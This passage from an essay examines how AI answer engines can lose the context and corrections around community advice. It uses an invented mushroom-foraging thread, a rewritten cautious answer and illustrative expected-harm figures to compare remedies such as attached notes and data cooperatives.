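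Community Notes, which let X users add missing context to other people's posts, are more promising. A similar feature in an answer engine would let experienced foragers object to its answers, which they could not do with FungiFriend because its conversations were private. But Reddit Answers often gives different answers to the same question, so a note on one answer might never reach the next reader. Attaching the note to the source comment would work better, provided the system always retrieved the two together.

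Measures for *protecting* context include usage policies, limits built into a product's interface, and data cooperatives, in which people pool their data and decide together how others may use it. A cooperative of foragers could require anyone who reuses its advice to include the corrections. To enforce this, it would have to detect when an answer had used its members' posts, which is difficult once a model has learned from them. Jain and colleagues note that researchers are working on ways to trace a model's output back to its training data.

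The paper also warns about specialised tools whose output only certain people can interpret, such as a diagnostic model built for doctors. A patient with unrestricted access might misread the result and not see a doctor. This resembles the forager's problem and suggests restricting who receives an answer instead of banning the topic. AndroidAPS already does this with its exam. A general answer engine could hardly set an exam before every question about mushrooms, and many people would go elsewhere.

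### The forager's reply with its context restored

The invented thread contains the newcomer's photographs, the hasty "that one is fine", two conflicting experiences and the local expert's warning. Suppose that an answer engine retrieves all of it, with the forum's rules, and that its instructions tell the model to look for objections and to say whom the advice was for. A reader in another country asks whether the species is edible, and it replies:

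> You shouldn't eat it yet, because nobody can tell from the name alone whether your mushroom is safe. In one foraging forum, a member said a different mushroom was fine after seeing photographs of it. A local expert then warned that a poisonous lookalike grows in that area and that the photographs couldn't rule it out. If anyone has eaten any of yours, you should contact a poison centre now. If not, you should ask someone who knows the species where you live to examine the whole mushroom.

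This answer is about three times as long as the two-sentence one that called the mushroom safe, but it takes less than a minute to read. It makes clear what the advice is about, includes the correction, and replaces "you may wish to consult an expert" with a step the reader can take before dinner. A link to the thread would let a careful reader check the answer, but the reader's safety doesn't depend on clicking it.

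The harm calculation from the beginning gives a rough idea of what this could achieve. Assume that the warning halves the chance that a reader without the assumed knowledge acts on the advice, from 0.20 to 0.10. Assume also that, with the objection in the answer itself, the chance of missing a correction falls from 0.95 to the forum's 0.30. The expected harm per 1,000 readers is then

1,000 × 0.70 × 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.10 = 2.1

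compared with 13.3 before and 0.3 in the forum. These values are as invented as the original ones. What they illustrate is that the risk can fall a long way and still be seven times the forum's, because 70% of the answer engine's readers still lack the knowledge, compared with 5% of the forum's.

The result also depends on someone in the thread having objected. In the first version of the example, the members examined the photographs and nobody had reason to mention a lookalike. If the model doesn't supply the warning from its training, the chance of missing a correction stays at 0.95, and the expected harm is about 6.7 per 1,000 readers.

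The reader most at risk is one who is sure of the species and wrong. They can answer every question honestly, decide that the warning is meant for beginners, and start cooking. They could send photographs, but the expert in this thread had said that photographs weren't enough. The newcomer in the forum could take the mushroom to the club for somebody to look at. The reader in another country has a much better answer than before, but still has to find someone who can examine the mushroom in person.
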